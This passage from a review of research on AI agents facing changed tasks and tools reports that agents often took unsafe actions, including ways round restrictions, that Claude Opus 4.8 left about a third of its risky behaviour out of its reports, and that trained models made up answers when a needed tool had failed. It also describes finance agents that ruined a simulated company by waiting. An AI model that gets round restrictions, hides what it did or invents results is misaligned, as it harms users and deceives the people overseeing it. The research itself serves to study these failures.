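The language model GPT-5.4 mini classified the runs. Experts who checked a sample agreed with its label for the type of behaviour 96.5 percent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro reassessed 150 of the flagged runs and also labelled 82 percent of them unsafe. Removing the other 18 percent from the total number of flagged runs would still leave more than half of all runs flagged.

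More reasoning effort did not make unsafe behaviour less common, although it had improved adaptation for most models in Singh and colleagues' tests, and it had made agents more likely to use an unexpected solution. Thinking longer seems to help agents find ways to continue a task without making them better at judging whether they should use them. Among OpenAI's models, five of the thirteen kinds of unsafe behaviour were more common in more capable models. These five, which include wider searches and ways round restrictions, require some ingenuity.

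Agents took two to three times as many steps in runs with faults as in runs without, but not because they were being cautious. The runs with unsafe behaviour were the longest, though this may be partly because a longer run offers more chances to do something risky. Cutting runs off after a set number of steps prevented some unsafe behaviour but left many tasks unfinished.

A smaller trial with Claude Opus 4.8 gave a similar rate, with medium- or high-risk behaviour in 53 of 80 runs. Opus 4.8 disclosed a larger share of this behaviour, omitting only 32 percent from its reports. Instructing the agent to persist until it reached its goal raised the number of incidents from 39 to 52.

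### Doing too little

Inaction can be just as harmful when a business is running out of money. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) put eleven models in charge of a simulated lending company's finances for 132 months. Each month the agent could try to raise money, update the accounts or wait. New money took up to six months to arrive, so an agent that acted only when cash was nearly gone would be too late.

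Only 16 percent of runs lasted the full period. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the economy turned from good to bad. Two finance professionals who managed the same company both survived. They built up large cash reserves in the first 20 months and used most of their monthly actions to keep the accounts up to date.

GPT-5.4 examined the company at the start, then waited in 99 percent of months until the money ran out. Qwen3.5-397B kept making forecasts but never updated the accounts and put off raising money. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, built up a reserve and survived in four of its five runs.

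The timing of the failures is only weak evidence that agents missed the downturn. Llama-3.3-70B never tried to raise money, and its companies lasted 38 months on average, so some may have failed in that period because they ran out of their initial cash. The results do show that an agent can ruin a company while avoiding every risky action.

### Training agents to adapt and to stop

Singh and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 terminal tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. In some versions of the training, they replaced half the tasks with changed ones.

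| Training | Success on original tasks | Success on changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| Original tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| Half changed, from different tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% |
| Half changed, from the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| As above, with a stated purpose for each action | 64.3% | 37.9% |

Ordinary training mostly improved performance on tasks where nothing had changed. Training on changed tasks more than doubled success on new changed tasks, and training on both the changed and unchanged forms of the same task helped a little more. In the last version, the model labelled each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Extra rewards for good patterns of labels added less than one point in two cases and cut success to 25 percent in a third case.

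The changed tasks in training and testing came from the same software, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the kinds of changes it makes. On the harder TB-Lite tasks, success after a change rose only from 2.7 to 5.0 percent. Engländer and colleagues also tried three other kinds of training, all based on imitating examples, without success. One of these methods removed and restored files partway through a task to simulate a changing environment.

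An agent can learn to adapt without learning when to stop. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to use simple search and calculation tools, and then changed the tools. In one test, a tool returned a message saying that it was obsolete and naming its replacement. A model trained by imitation tended to treat this message as a normal result and invent the rest, while one trained by reinforcement learning switched to the new tool.

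In a second test, a necessary tool failed completely and had no substitute, so the right response was to say that the task was impossible. The imitation-trained model answered as if nothing had happened. The other model often noted that the tool seemed to be unavailable but made up an answer anyway. Lv and colleagues suggest that its training had rewarded answers and never included a task that had no answer.

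They then added different kinds of disrupted examples to the imitation training:

| Added examples | Change in accuracy when a tool names its replacement | Correct refusals after a fatal failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | −45.3 points | 0.2% |
| Surprises the model can recover from | −3.2 points | 1.7% |
| Fatal failures | −36.5 points | 99.2% |
| Both, plus renamed tools | −5.3 points | 99.6% |

Practice recovering from surprises removed almost all of the loss of accuracy but did not teach the model to refuse. Practice with fatal failures had nearly the opposite effect. This is the clearest experimental evidence that revising a plan and stopping are separate skills in a language model, although it comes from one small, old model. Another limitation is that the refusals were for tasks that could not succeed. Stopping when an action would work but might do damage is harder, because it requires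 a judgement like the one in the pause rule.

### Fast progress at working out unfamiliar rules

Many of these results come from models that are no longer current. The strongest model Singh and colleagues tested was GPT-5.5, and Jha and colleagues ran most of their tests on GPT-5. Studies from October and November 2026 show that some later models still miss changes, but the October studies came out before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

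Scores on one related test have risen quickly. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of turn-based games without instructions, in which a player has to explore, infer the goal and work out how the game responds. People can solve all of them. The leading models scored under 1 percent in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 percent by July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup in November, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

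ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how much information a model can retain. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard setup carries forward only the notes a model saves, while an alternative also preserves its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.7 percent for Fable 5.2 and 100 percent for GPT-6.2. In another November post, Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup.

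Working out unfamiliar rules is close to diagnosing a change, the stage at which Grok-4.20 fell furthest behind GPT-5.5. Current models may therefore do much better than the older ones once they realise that something is different. But these games don't test whether a model notices that rules it has relied on no longer hold, as a deployed agent must, because players know from the first move that the rules are unknown. A wrong move in a game also harms nobody, so even a perfect score isn't evidence that a model would stop and ask before deleting a customer's files.
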